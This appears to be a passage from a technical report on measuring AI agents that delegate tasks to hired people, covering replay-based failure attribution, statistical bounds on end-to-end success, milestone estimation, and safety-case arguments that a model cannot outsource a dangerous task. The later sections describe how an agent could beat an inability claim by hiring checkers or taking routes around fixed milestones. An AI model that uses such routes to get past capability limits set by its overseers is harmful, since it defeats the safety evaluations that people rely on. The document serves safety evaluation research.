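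A diagnosis counts as confirmed if at least two of the three reruns succeed. It counts as refuted if, in at least two reruns, the agents carry out the edit but the system makes little or no progress. When the agents don't carry out the edit, the test is usually inconclusive.

| Tasks | Attempts edited | Reruns that succeeded | Confirmed | Partly confirmed | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
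| AssistantBench, web research | 72 | 17.6% | 15.3% | 4.2% | 13.9% | 66.7% |
| GAIA, mixed difficulty | 99 | 17.6% | 16.2% | 5.1% | 21.2% | 57.6% |
| GAIA, easiest level | 63 | 27.5% | 34.9% | 12.7% | 23.8% | 28.6% |
| GSMPlus, mathematics, in a second system | 198 | 49.0% | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

One refuted diagnosis blamed the web-browsing agent for not finding a data file. The edit told it to open the file, which it had already done in the original run, and the reruns failed again. In an inconclusive case, the edit told the same agent to jump to the bottom of an article, but it had no tool for that and scrolled down one page instead. The browsing agent is a worker, so the missing tool lies outside the four stages. After the researchers added the tool and improved the handling of PDF files, DoVer could repair three of the inconclusive cases.

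Timing mattered too. Two methods that reviewed the run only at its end, then revised the answer or continued for one more round, rescued none of the 26 GAIA failures of mixed difficulty. But Ma, Zhang and colleagues report no control that reran the same steps without an edit, so some of the runs DoVer rescued might have succeeded on a second try anyway.

### Two errors, or two repairs

An agent surveying prices might plan only northern visits and also average all the prices together. Replaying the run with just one of these errors corrected still produces a bad survey, so replay identifies no decisive error. The written definition assumes that everything after the correction goes right, so under it the plan is the only decisive error.

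The experimenter can deal with this by leaving the corrected plan in place while testing the later steps, and reporting both errors together. Testing every pair of steps soon requires many reruns, since a run of 20 steps has 190 pairs. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) estimates Shapley values for steps that interact, but tests the method only on synthetic examples.

A failed run may also have several possible repairs. In one failure from ReplayRCA, the agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries, and its email at step 43 was missing or incomplete. With a better email at that step, all five reruns succeeded, compared with one of five with the original action. Looking up a particular order at step 34 also helped. Three reruns succeeded with the lookup and none without it.

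The "earliest" rule selects step 34, even though the repair at step 43 worked better and the evidence for step 34 is weaker. Chance alone would produce a split of three to none about once in twelve tries. When another model looked up a different order at step 34, only one rerun in five succeeded. Testing the wrong correction can therefore hide a step's responsibility for the failure.

### Success by luck

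Suppose the agent would succeed in 30% of reruns without any correction. That rate is realistic. In ReplayRCA, reruns from a random step with the original action succeeded 27.7% of the time, even though ReplayRCA selected failures from which the agent seldom recovered. One successful rerun is therefore weak evidence that the corrected step caused the failure. An experimenter who tests five steps that didn't cause the failure, once each, has an 83% chance of seeing at least one success and blaming the wrong step. DoVer's rule of requiring two successes in three reruns only lowers the chance of wrongly blaming any one such step from 30% to 22%.

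The number of reruns needed depends on how much the right correction helps. If it raises the chance of success from 30% to 80%, seven reruns are enough. The experimenter blames the step if at least five reruns succeed, which happens for 3% of steps that didn't cause the failure and 85% of steps that did. If the correction raises the chance only to 60%, the experimenter needs 17 reruns and at least nine successes to keep false alarms below 5% and still catch 80% of the steps that caused the failure.

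These numbers assume that the experimenter already knows the 30% baseline. Otherwise, they have to measure it by replaying the original output from the same step. Testing the larger correction then takes about a dozen reruns with it and a dozen without it, and testing the smaller one takes about 33 of each. Whether an error is decisive becomes a matter of degree, so the experimenter has to decide in advance how large a rise in the chance of success will count.

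### When a later check should have caught the error

Suppose a survey worker reports the loaf at 11.90, the agent accepts the list, and the final comparison is wrong. Assume the agent catches such errors 80% of the time, gets a correct list on the second visit, never rejects correct work, and combines correct lists properly 90% of the time.

| Step in the failed run | Chance of success if somebody corrects this step | Chance of success if the agent continues after the original step |
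|---|---|---|
| Worker reports 11.90 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Agent accepts the list | 0.90 | 0 |
| Agent combines the lists | 0 | 0 |

Correcting either the report or the decision to accept it would probably have saved the survey. The "earliest" rule assigns the failure to the report, and so to the worker, whom the developer can't reprogram. But verification is meant to catch this kind of error, and the survey was still likely to succeed when the bad report came in.

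*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a rival definition, which places the failure at the earliest step after which every feasible way of continuing ends in failure. This definition blames the agent's check, because a later checker is responsible if its job is to catch a mistake and it misses it.

Few failures are strictly inevitable, because a model's output is partly random and the model might still look at the bread again, so an experimenter needs a threshold. *Not Every Divergence Should Be Suppressed* (2026), which studies how models learn from stronger ones, continues a run several times from an error and several times with the error undone. It calls the error recoverable if at least half of the continuations from it succeed, and irreversible but avoidable if at most a quarter succeed and undoing the error brings success at least half the time. It treats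 all other cases as ambiguous. By these thresholds, the false price is a recoverable error, unlike the decision to accept it.

The rival definition has a problem when the checker accepts everything. The survey is then certain to fail once the worker reports 11.90, so a replay would place the point of no return at that report. Under Chen, Wang and colleagues' verbal rule, the checker would still be at fault because checking was its job, but their formula doesn't take agents' jobs into account.

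The TraceElephant benchmark has 220 failed runs from three systems without human workers. GPT-4o found the labelled step in 30.3% of them when it had each agent's full inputs, and in about 17% when it had only the outputs. Replay raised the 30.3% to 33.3%, a much smaller gain than in AgentFail. One reason may be that the replay stops three steps after the correction, to limit the influence of later chance events. It therefore shows whether the agent's behaviour improves in those steps, but not whether the task then succeeds.

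For an agent that delegates, the inevitability rule works better when the error began with the worker, which the experiment holds fixed. If evaluators applied the rule to every failure, they would blame verification for many that began with a bad brief. They should therefore record both where the error began and where the agent lost its last good chance to recover.

### Replaying work that people did

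Even without a language model, a run restored from a saved state can differ from the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, restored 24 saved states of a test environment whose tools failed at random. When tools failed 5% of the time, 9 of the 24 restored runs differed from the original, and when tools failed 20% of the time, 20 differed. The saved states lacked the position of the random-number generator, and adding it made all 24 match. Copies restored from the same saved state always matched one another, so only a comparison with the original run could reveal the problem. The differences never changed the final result in this test.

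A person can't be restored to an earlier state. A worker who receives a corrected brief remembers the earlier visit, knows where the milk is and may guess that something was wrong with the earlier report. A new worker doesn't have those memories, but may be more or less careful than the original one. Shops may also have changed their prices. Each rerun also sends six people out again. At RentAHuman's median rate of $25, seven reruns cost $1,050, and a dozen with the correction plus a dozen without it cost $3,600, to test one suspected step in one failed survey.

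The agent's own work is cheaper to replay. As in oracle substitution, the experimenter can rerun integration on the stored lists. They can also show the agent the same brief, list and photograph to see whether it accepts the 11.90 figure again. If it now rejects the list, the experimenter needs another report from that shop to continue the replay. Paying for a few duplicate visits during the original survey can help here.

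The agent can rewrite a brief from the saved plan without sending anyone out. It might write the milk brief 20 times. If 18 versions leave out the carton size, the omission is a habit, and if only one does, it was probably an accident. Neither result shows whether the omission caused the failure. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) similarly replays single decisions in software because full reruns are expensive and can drift. In the AI Village, anyone with a saved copy of the plan could have had Opus 4.1 write the questionnaire several times and counted how many versions included a second group.

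To learn whether a better brief would have changed the result, the experimenter has to use new workers, giving a random half the original brief and the rest the corrected one. This measures how much the correction helps workers of that kind, but not what the original worker would have done with it.

It is therefore cheaper to work backwards, starting with integration and verification. If correcting one of them makes the survey succeed, the experimenter has found a decisive error after paying for at most one extra visit. Showing that it was the earliest decisive error requires testing the briefs and the plan as well, and those tests account for the $3,600.

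## From stage scores to a bound on the whole

Running a whole task can be too expensive or too dangerous, so an evaluator may have a score for each of the four stages but no end-to-end success rate. The evaluator then has to work out from the scores how often the agent could succeed. In the worked example, the scores were 0.6 for decomposition, 0.7 for instruction writing, 0.8 for verification and 0.9 for integration. These scores either fix the success rate at 0.302 or only place it between 0 and 0.6, depending on how the evaluator obtained them.

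### The chain rule

Suppose the agent carries out 1,000 price surveys and an expert judges every stage of each one. The plan is good in 600 surveys. In 420 of those 600, the briefs are good too. In 336 of those 420, the agent also checks the results correctly, and in 302 of those 336 it also combines them correctly. If a survey succeeds only when all four stages do, the success rate is

(600/1,000) × (420/600) × (336/420) × (302/336) = 302/1,000.

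The numbers in the middle cancel, so the product is exact whatever made the stages fail. This is the chain rule of probability. With *D*, *W*, *V* and *I* for success at decomposition, instruction writing, verification and integration,

P(success) = P(*D*) × P(*W* | *D*) × P(*V* | *D*, *W*) × P(*I* | *D*, *W*, *V*),

where the bar means "given". Each factor is a conditional stage score, which is how often a stage succeeds given that the stages before it succeeded.

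The chain rule doesn't assume independence, but it requires scores from runs in which the agent did the earlier stages itself and got them right. An evaluator who has such runs could count the successes instead, so the conditional scores don't save any work. They do show where the other runs failed.

### Multiplying separate scores

Testing each stage separately, on its own set of inputs, takes less work. The product is still 0.302, but it is now only an estimate of the true success rate, which it equals if the stages succeed or fail independently. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) draws the same distinction between multiplying each step's overall accuracy and multiplying the conditional accuracies.

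Differences in difficulty between tasks usually raise the true success rate above the product of the average stage scores. Suppose half of the tasks are easy, with stage scores of 0.9, 0.95, 1 and 1, and half are hard, with scores of 0.3, 0.45, 0.6 and 0.8. The averages are 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and their product is 0.30. But the agent succeeds on 85.5% of the easy tasks and 6.5% of the hard ones, so its overall success rate is 0.46. The evaluator can avoid this error by multiplying the scores within each task, or at least within each level of difficulty, before averaging.

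A hidden common cause can have a larger effect. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which every step of a run succeeds if a hidden condition holds and fails if it doesn't. If the condition holds in 10% of runs, two steps tested separately each score 0.1. The product of their scores is 0.01, but the agent completes both steps in 10% of runs.

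The true rate can also be lower than the product. An agent with a fixed budget might plan carefully in some surveys and have no money left for checking, but plan badly and check well in others. It then rarely fails at both stages in the same survey, so more surveys contain at least one failure.

### The weakest stage

If a task needs all four stages, the agent can't succeed more often than it succeeds at its weakest stage. Its success rate is therefore at most 0.6, whether or not failures at different stages are related. The rate equals 0.6 if every later failure happens on a task that already has a bad plan.

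The lowest possible rate comes from adding up the failures. The stages fail on 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of tasks, which adds up to 100%. If no task suffers two failures, every task suffers exactly one, and the agent never succeeds. For *n* stages with scores *p*₁ to *pₙ*, the limits are

max(0, *p*₁ + … + *pₙ* − (*n* − 1)) ≤ P(success) ≤ min(*p*₁, …, *pₙ*).

Statisticians call these the Fréchet inequalities. They allow the same four scores to produce a success rate almost twice as high as 0.302, so 0.302 is not an upper bound.

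### Three bug fixes in a row

*ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) provides data for comparing these rules. The researchers gave coding agents 100 chains of related bugs, nearly all with three bugs in the same program. The agents did not hire anyone, and each step is a whole repair rather than one of the four stages of delegation. In one condition, the agent started each bug with the earlier bugs correctly fixed. In the other, it continued from its own fixes, right or wrong. The researchers tried three ways of managing an agent's context, and in one of them the main agent passed file viewing and editing to helper models. These are the averages for Claude Opus 4.7 across the three methods, with the products added.

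| Starting point | First bug | Second bug | Third bug | Product | Whole chain fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct earlier fixes | 60.0% | 68.0% | 72.0% | 29.4% | 22.3% |
| The agent's own earlier fixes | 60.0% | 38.0% | 24.0% | 5.5% | 18.3% |

The scores for single bugs leave out the three longer chains, which could change the last column by at most about three points.

When the agent built on its own work, it fixed the whole chain more than three times as often as the product of the stage scores predicts. The agent was much more likely to fix the third bug when it had fixed the first two, so its successes clustered. Its success rate on the whole chain did not exceed 24.0%, the ceiling set by the lowest stage score.

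When the agent started from correct fixes, the product was about 7 points too high. Earlier mistakes can't explain this, since the agent never had to build on them. The likelier reason is that Jin and colleagues kept only chains in which another model had fixed more than half of the bugs. This removed the chains with several hard bugs and spread the remaining failures more evenly across chains. With 100 chains, chance could also explain some of the gap. A success rate below the product therefore doesn't prove that early errors damaged later work.

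Across all seven models, the share of individual bugs fixed fell from 58.9% when earlier fixes were correct to 36.5% when the agents relied on their own earlier fixes. The share of whole chains fixed fell only from 20.0% to 17.0%, because many of the extra failures came after the agent had already failed to fix an earlier bug and could no longer complete the chain. The 36.5% is therefore not an average of conditional scores, which would count only bugs that follow successful fixes.

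### Perfect inputs and the agent's own good inputs

A conditional score depends on the agent's own successful work, but a stage test usually starts from an expert's work. Even if the agent's work and the expert's work both pass, they may lead to different results at the next stage.

For example, an agent's plan may name twelve suitable shops but give no addresses. An expert would accept it, yet the agent writes worse briefs from it than from the expert's own plan. Suppose the agent writes good briefs for 70% of expert plans but only 50% of its own good plans. The success rate is then 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.216, so the estimate of 0.302 is too high. The estimate can also be too low, because the agent may remember why it chose each shop in its own plan, while an expert's plan doesn't include those reasons. If the agent writes good briefs for 85% of its own good plans, the success rate is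 0.367.

In *Benchmarking the Residual*, Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) propose measuring this difference. The evaluator fixes the stages and starting points in advance, multiplies the stage scores, and compares the product with the success rate of full runs. An agent that makes each of four repairs 80% of the time should complete all four 41% of the time. If it does so only 10% of the time, something in the full run lowers success, but the comparison doesn't show what. If the success rate is higher than the product, the agent may be recovering from errors or learning from feedback during the run.

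Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *SWE-Milestone* that coding agents score above 80% when they start each task from prepared code, but at most 38.03% when they build on their own code. Peng and colleagues point out that nobody has multiplied the isolated scores along the chains of dependent tasks. Part of the drop may therefore come simply from needing several successes in a row.

The product is a bound only under stricter conditions. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) shows that the product is a floor if each score is the lowest the agent could have after any correct earlier work. According to Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues, it is a ceiling for a single pass through the stages if each score is the highest the agent could have after any possible history. An average over a set of test inputs meets neither condition. To defend 0.302 as a ceiling,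 an evaluator would have to know, for instance, that no plan the agent might produce lets it write good briefs more than 70% of the time.

### A ceiling from oracle substitution

Oracle substitution gives a ceiling on success without assuming anything about how the stages depend on each other, as long as perfecting a stage never lowers success (monotonicity).

1. Start with the agent doing all four stages. Call its success rate *E*.
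2. Make instruction writing perfect. By monotonicity, success is at least *E*.
3. Make verification perfect as well. Success is still at least *E*.
4. Make integration perfect as well. Success is still at least *E*, and the agent now does only decomposition.

The last step is the all-but-one arm for decomposition, so *E* can't exceed success in that arm. The same argument works for each of the other stages. If *A* with a subscript stands for success in the arm where the agent does only that stage, then

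*E* ≤ min(*A*_D, *A*_W, *A*_V, *A*_I) = min(0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9) = 0.6.

The number matches the weakest-stage ceiling, but the two rules can disagree on a real agent. The weakest-stage rule assumes a task succeeds only if every stage does. An agent that accepts every price list scores zero at catching errors, so the rule would put its success rate at zero. But the agent can still succeed when its workers are right, as it did on 40% of tasks in the earlier example. The all-but-one arm for verification counts those successes because the experimenter scores the finished survey rather than the stage.

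Any arm with at least one oracle gives a ceiling, and the ceiling is tighter with fewer oracles. In the worked example, perfecting only integration gives a ceiling of 0.336. Arms with oracles at every stage but one give looser ceilings, but the agent performs only one stage. The evaluator can therefore test verification on old price lists and avoid letting the agent run a dangerous task from start to finish.

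### When the true rate exceeds the ceiling

A ceiling that is higher than necessary is still correct. At least four conditions can push the true rate above the ceiling, and these should worry an evaluator more.

**Later stages can repair earlier errors.** An agent that plans only northern visits may notice the gap when it combines the results and then send someone south. On web tasks, agents in *When to Intervene?* (2026) recovered unaided from 66 of 201 errors (32.8%). But *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites data from 2,518 runs in which agents often failed to recover from a first mistake and rarely caught their own errors. If the later stages were otherwise perfect and rescued a third of bad plans, an agent with a decomposition score of 0.6 would succeed 73% of the time, which is higher than the 60% given by both the weakest-stage ceiling and the product.

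The all-but-one ceiling holds only if the expert acting as the oracle can make any repair that the agent could make. Otherwise the "perfect" later stages are worse than the agent's own at repairing errors, and the ceiling may be too low. This differs from measuring a substitution gain, where the expert shouldn't repair other stages.

**Retries can raise success above the single-attempt ceiling.** The score of 0.302 describes one pass through the stages. If the agent can start over twice and recognises when it has succeeded, its success rate is 1 − 0.698³ = 0.66, which is above the supposed ceiling of 0.6. If it keeps its good work and gets two tries at each stage, the rate is 0.84 × 0.91 × 0.96 × 0.99 = 0.73. Both figures assume that the tries are independent. Single-attempt scores therefore underestimate an agent that can retry, and an all-but-one arm gives a valid ceiling only if it allows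 as many attempts as the agent will have in use. Checking and repairing can also lower success. In Dastidar's formula for such loops, this happens when false alarms damage more correct work than the repairs save.

**A perfect input can make the next stage perform worse.** Monotonicity then fails, as it did in the image captioner, and the all-but-one ceiling can be too low. If a comparison of arms shows that adding an oracle lowers success by more than chance would explain, the argument for the ceiling no longer holds. With one way of managing context, GPT-5.5 fixed 25 of Jin and colleagues' 100 chains when it built on its own earlier work and 23 when it built on correct earlier fixes. This illustrates the pattern to look for, although a difference of two chains is well within chance.

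**The agent skips a stage.** An agent might pay a market-research company to answer the client's whole question instead of splitting up the price survey. Its decomposition score then doesn't affect the result, and a ceiling based on that score is too low. An all-but-one arm has the same problem if it forces the agent to follow the expert's plan, since the agent might do better with its own approach.

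### Adding sampling error

The rules above treat the scores as known, but an evaluator has only a sample. Suppose an agent fails all 60 trials in one all-but-one arm. If its true success rate is *p*, the chance of 60 failures is (1 − *p*)⁶⁰. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%.

An evaluator who runs four arms and reports the lowest upper limit has four chances to get one that is too low by luck. One remedy is to divide the 5% error probability equally among the arms. For an arm with no successes in 60 trials, the limit then becomes 1 − 0.0125^(1/60) ≈ 7.0%. For an arm with 36 successes in 60 trials, a measured rate of 0.6, the correction raises the limit from about 0.71 to about 0.74.

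If the agent fails every trial in all four arms, the evaluator can set a limit below 7.0%. Under monotonicity, the agent's end-to-end success rate is no higher than its success rate in any arm, so 240 failures across the arms are no more likely than 240 failures on the whole task. The limit is then 1 − 0.05^(1/240) ≈ 1.2%. The evaluator has to choose this test before seeing the results, and cannot claim this limit if any trial succeeds. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues describe a similar result by Bishop and Povyakalo for systems that fail only when every component fails. If the components' failures can depend on one another in any way, testing the components gives no stronger a bound than testing the whole system the same number of times.

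Multiplying the four limits of 4.9% would give about 1 in 180,000. This is more than two thousand times smaller than 1.2%, and the whole difference comes from assuming the stages are independent.

The trials also have to be independent. Sixty trials could consist of six attempts at each of ten tasks. If the agent always succeeds or always fails on a given task, the repeats add nothing, and the evaluator has seen only ten independent failures. The upper limit for new tasks of the same kind is then 26%. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that even perfect knowledge of an agent's success rates on the tasks in a benchmark leaves uncertainty about other tasks.

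Peng and colleagues give an approximate formula for the variance of the product's logarithm. If the evaluator tests stage *i* *mᵢ* times and finds a score of *qᵢ*, the variance is about the sum of (1 − *qᵢ*)/(*mᵢqᵢ*) over all stages. With 60 tests per stage, the estimate of 0.302 has a 95% interval from about 0.22 to 0.41. This interval accounts only for sampling error, not for dependence between stages or unrepresentative inputs.

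### The milestone method

*Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (Phuong et al., Google DeepMind, 2024) presents methods for estimating models' success on tasks they almost never completed. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale et al., 2024) describes and tests two of these methods, one of which is the milestone method.

1. Divide the task into milestones that the agent has to pass in a fixed order.
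2. For each milestone, start the agent as if it had already passed the earlier ones, using a human-written solution.
3. Run the agent several times from there and record how often it passes.
4. Multiply the pass rates.

Phuong and colleagues combined the rates with a Bayesian calculation, but simply multiplying them shows the idea. Suppose an agent passes each of four milestones 10% of the time, so it completes the task once in 10,000 runs. An evaluator who ran the whole task 400 times would have a 96% chance of seeing no success. With 100 runs from each milestone, the evaluator would see about ten passes at each, and the product would usually be within a factor of two of the true rate. Højmark and colleagues prove that, if the milestones are necessary steps, the product never varies more than a direct estimate with the same number of runs for each.

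They also found that the method is biased. They tested it on ten multi-step tasks that involved running code and solving puzzles, mostly with GPT-4o, a 2024 model. They ran each task 100 times from start to finish and 100 times from each milestone. The true success rate fell outside the method's 97.5% interval on one task when they counted a full run as a success only if the agent passed every milestone in order. When they counted any run with the right final answer as a success, the true rate fell outside the interval on seven tasks, and the method consistently underestimated it.

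The agents had found other routes. In a treasure hunt through a series of folders, the milestone estimate was 39%. The agent passed every milestone in order in 46% of the full runs, but gave the right final answer in 79%. This bias comes from fixing the route in advance, so better models won't remove it. They may find more ways around the milestones.

The one miss under strict grading shows how much the estimate depends on the starting input. Only 7 of 100 runs passed the first milestone, all with poor work. Starting the second milestone from those runs gave an estimated overall completion rate of 0.1%, while starting it from a human-written solution gave 4.3%. The agent completed 1 of its 100 full runs, which is too few to tell which estimate was closer.

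### The expert best-of-N method

When an agent can't pass a milestone at all, Phuong and colleagues measure how much help it needs. At each step, the model writes *N* possible continuations, and software ranks them by how likely the model was to produce them. An expert goes down the list and picks the first one that makes progress. Picking the continuation ranked *i* counts as log₂(*i*(*i* + 1)) bits of information from the expert. The estimated chance of success is the product of 1/(*i*(*i* + 1)) over all the steps.

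If the expert picks the first continuation, then the third, then the second, the estimate is 1/2 × 1/12 × 1/6 = 1/144, or 0.7%. The weights can't be right in general, because even the first choice counts as only 1/2, so a task with ten trivial steps gets an estimate of 1 in 1,024 even if the agent never makes a mistake. In one of Højmark and colleagues' tasks, the agent only had to keep doubling a number. It succeeded in 96% of runs, but the method estimated its success rate at 0.4%.

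Across the ten tasks, the estimates were only weakly related to the true rates and were always too low. Højmark and colleagues trace the problem to the weights. A correct weight would compare how often the agent takes a step on its own with how often it takes that step when the expert chooses. If nearly every continuation makes progress, the weight should be close to 1. They conclude that the method is unreliable for safety decisions.

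### From one attempt to many

Phuong and colleagues' bound covers one complete trial, but an agent in use may try many times. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues worked out what the same kind of evidence implies for repeated attempts. They reanalysed "Implement paper", a task with four milestones, where Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini Ultra had both failed all ten runs from every milestone. Phuong and colleagues' 97.5% upper bound on the chance of success in a single trial was below 1 in 2,700.

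The reanalysis calculates how many attempts the agent could make before its chance of finishing the task might exceed 1%, with 97.5% confidence. An attempt is one try at one milestone. This number depends on how much progress the agent loses when it fails.

| What the agent loses when it fails | Attempts for which the evidence keeps the risk below 1% |
|---|---|
| All its progress | 185 |
| Only that attempt | 10 |

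An agent needs four successes to finish a task and makes *B* attempts, each with a small probability *p* of success. If every failure sends it back to the start, the four successes must come in a row, and its chance of finishing is roughly *Bp*⁴. If it keeps its progress, they can come at any time, and the chance is roughly (*Bp*)⁴/24. A delegating agent is closer to the second case, because when one worker's price list is wrong, the agent still has its plan, its briefs and the other lists.

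Even these figures depend on strong conditions. They assume that the agent can't skip a milestone or find another route, and that its chance of passing a milestone after any history is no higher than its chance from the prepared starting point. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues state that the tests don't check this last condition. It fails if the agent improves with practice or if one hidden cause affects every attempt. If the milestones can depend on one another in any way, the forty failures support only an upper bound of about 9% on the chance of success in a single complete trial.

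### Better estimates of rare success

Højmark and colleagues recommended borrowing methods for rare events from physics and engineering, and researchers have since applied several to language models. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) shifts computing effort towards the most informative unfinished outputs. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) breaks a rare outcome into a series of less rare ones and multiplies their conditional probabilities. It collects samples for each outcome in the series from those that reached the previous one, so it doesn't need an expert's version of the earlier steps.

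*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) samples from an altered model that fails more often, then reweights the results to match the original model. The expert method lacks weights of this kind. The estimate can still be badly wrong if the altered model rarely produces some failures that the original model is prone to.

These three papers estimate how often a model writes something harmful or otherwise undesirable, not how often an agent completes a delegated task. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the whole field as still in its infancy. Weighted ensemble sampling is also harder to use when an agent delegates to people, because it copies a promising unfinished output and continues each copy separately. Continuing copies of a text takes only computing time, but each copy of a half-finished price survey would need its own workers and shop visits.

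## What the bound supports in a claim that a model cannot outsource a task

A ceiling on end-to-end success is only part of an inability claim. Developers make these claims in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting. To argue that a model can't outsource a dangerous task, they have to show that the ceiling still holds when the agent can get help from other people.

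### The argument and its evidence

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The task needs outsourcing, because the agent can't do all of it alone.
2. Outsourcing the task needs all four stages.
3. The agent fails at one stage even when the other three are perfect.
4. Nobody else will supply that stage.
5. Therefore, the agent can't do the task.

The evidence for premise 1 comes from solo trials, in which the agent has tools and computing time but nobody to hire. If it sometimes succeeds alone, its skill at delegating doesn't matter.

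Ablation tests premise 2, which holds if removing any one stage always reduces success to zero. Removing verification often leaves success above zero, because an agent that accepts everything can still succeed when its workers are right. In that case, the developer can drop premise 2 and rely on the all-but-one ceiling, which assumes monotonicity instead.

The all-but-one arm tests premise 3, but it can only show that the agent rarely succeeds. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) gives 0.1% as an example of an acceptable chance of AI systems causing a catastrophe over a whole deployment. An evaluator would need nearly 3,000 trials without a success to bring the 95% upper limit on the chance of success per attempt down to 0.1%. An agent that succeeded at that rate would still have a 63% chance of at least one success in 1,000 independent attempts.

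The usual arms do not test premise 4, because the experimenter decides who supplies each stage. Whether the premise is true depends on the agent's user and on who is available for hire.

### When a person supplies the missing stage

Suppose an agent is bad at verification, and the experimenter has a person check the work instead. The rise in success shows a developer who wants to repair the agent how much its poor checking matters. A safety evaluator can use the success rate with the person's help to estimate what the two can do together. If the agent can get such a person's help, its poor checking is no longer a reason to consider it safe.

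That person may be the agent's user. A user who wants the dangerous task done has a motive to write the plan or check the work for free. In a misuse case, premise 4 is therefore false for any stage the user can do competently.

An agent without such a user has to hire help. Zhu and Cai warn against treating every human intervention as evidence that a system isn't agentic. An agent that pays somebody for a plan and carries it out has still done the task.

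Premise 4 might be true because somebody who plans or checks a whole job usually learns more about its purpose than a worker who does one small part, and may refuse the job or report it. The necessary expertise may also be rare. Stage scores don't measure either point, so the developer needs separate evidence for each.

### A checker who raises success from 2% to 40%

Suppose an agent succeeds at 2% of price surveys without a human checker and 40% with one. Each survey uses six workers at RentAHuman's median rate of $25, or $150 in total. If the checker charges $25 for each worker's list, an attempt with the checker costs $300. Hiring an expert instead might cost $500 per survey.

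| Who checks | Cost per attempt | Success per attempt | Average cost per success | Chance of a success with $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | $150 | 2% | $7,500 | 11% |
| A $150 checker | $300 | 40% | $750 | 78% |
| A $500 checker | $650 | 40% | $1,625 | 40% |

The $1,000 budget comes from *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), which assumes that a low-skilled attacker has at most that much money and several weeks. With this budget, the cheaper checker makes an otherwise unlikely success likely. Hiring a checker would lower the average cost per success at any fee below $2,850 per attempt. These figures assume that attempts are independent and that somebody can recognise a correct survey, which the agent may be unable to do alone.

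The agent also has to find a good checker. Suppose a bad one leaves success at 2%. If the agent chooses a good checker half the time, its overall success rate is 21%. If it does so one time in ten, the rate is 5.8%, still almost three times what it achieves alone.

Judging checkers is a different skill from checking, though an agent that is bad at checking may be bad at both. For the price survey, the agent could plant errors in a few lists and hire an applicant who finds them. An evaluator can test directly whether hiring helps by adding an arm in which the agent has a fixed budget and may hire real people for any stage of a harmless task. If success stays near 2%, premise 4 has some support for that task, budget and pool of workers. If it approaches 40%, the inability claim fails, even though the agent's own checking is no better.

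The 40% also depends on who does the checking. Evaluators often pay experts, who may be better than anyone the agent could hire, in which case 40% is too high. The figure may be too low if the expert follows a fixed procedure, because a committed accomplice would work longer and offer advice. Goemans and colleagues raise a similar concern about studies in which people use a model to attempt a task, since participants may not match real attackers in skill or determination. Evaluators should therefore recruit some checkers through the channels and at the prices available to the agent, and report experts' results separately.

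The team's success rate can't be calculated from its members' separate scores. *The Competence Shadow* (2026) cites a field experiment with 758 consultants in which AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities. In that experiment the AI was helping people, but a person helping an agent could also lower the agent's performance.

### How safety-case templates treat human help

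Clymer and colleagues define an inability argument as a claim that AI systems can't cause unacceptable outcomes "in any realistic setting". In their standard version, a red team lists strategies that users or AI systems might follow to cause harm. It then designs proxy tasks, safe tests chosen so that a system that fails them can't carry out those strategies. The developer shows that the system fails these tasks even after training on human demonstrations, and that this will remain true throughout deployment.

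One of their example proxies is whether an AI system can set up a Mechanical Turk account by itself. This tests whether an agent can reach workers, but not whether it can direct them. An agent that opens an account might still write useless briefs, and one that fails at the sign-up page might manage workers well through an account its user opened.

Goemans and colleagues adapt the inability argument to cyberattacks. Their example claim is that the system can't raise a technically educated non-expert to the level of a more skilled attacker. The threat therefore includes a person working with the model, but the model is assisting the person's attack. They leave threats from autonomous AI systems to future research and call such capabilities speculative, which is now out of date.

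Their template also allows tests in which a person prompts or guides an agent. Evaluators can vary this help to "identify the minimum amount of external support required for the model to succeed". They could do this stage by stage with one-oracle arms, then price the cheapest help that makes the agent succeed. However, the helper in these tests is an evaluator, and neither template's standard argument includes a step showing that the agent couldn't hire the missing skill.

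### What changed in company frameworks

AI companies set capability thresholds that call for stronger safeguards, and some of the wording about human help has changed. In February 2026, one threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covered systems that could "significantly help threat actors", such as "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", to develop the most destructive chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic revised this threshold in May, and the July version describes a model that can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" such work requires. A model meets this threshold if a well-resourced team could use it to do what would otherwise require recruiting one of a few world-leading specialists.

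Under the new wording, a team can already hire capable people, and the question is whether the model supplies expertise the team can't hire. For a mixed team, this is a better question than whether the model can do everything alone. It still doesn't directly cover the reverse case, in which an agent runs the project and hires people for what it can't do.

Some thresholds in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* cover help to novices or experts, while others cover systems that complete a task "without human intervention". An agent that did almost all of a task and paid somebody to do the rest might not meet the second kind of threshold if it is read strictly. The agent could still cross a threshold of the first kind if it gave an expert enough help.

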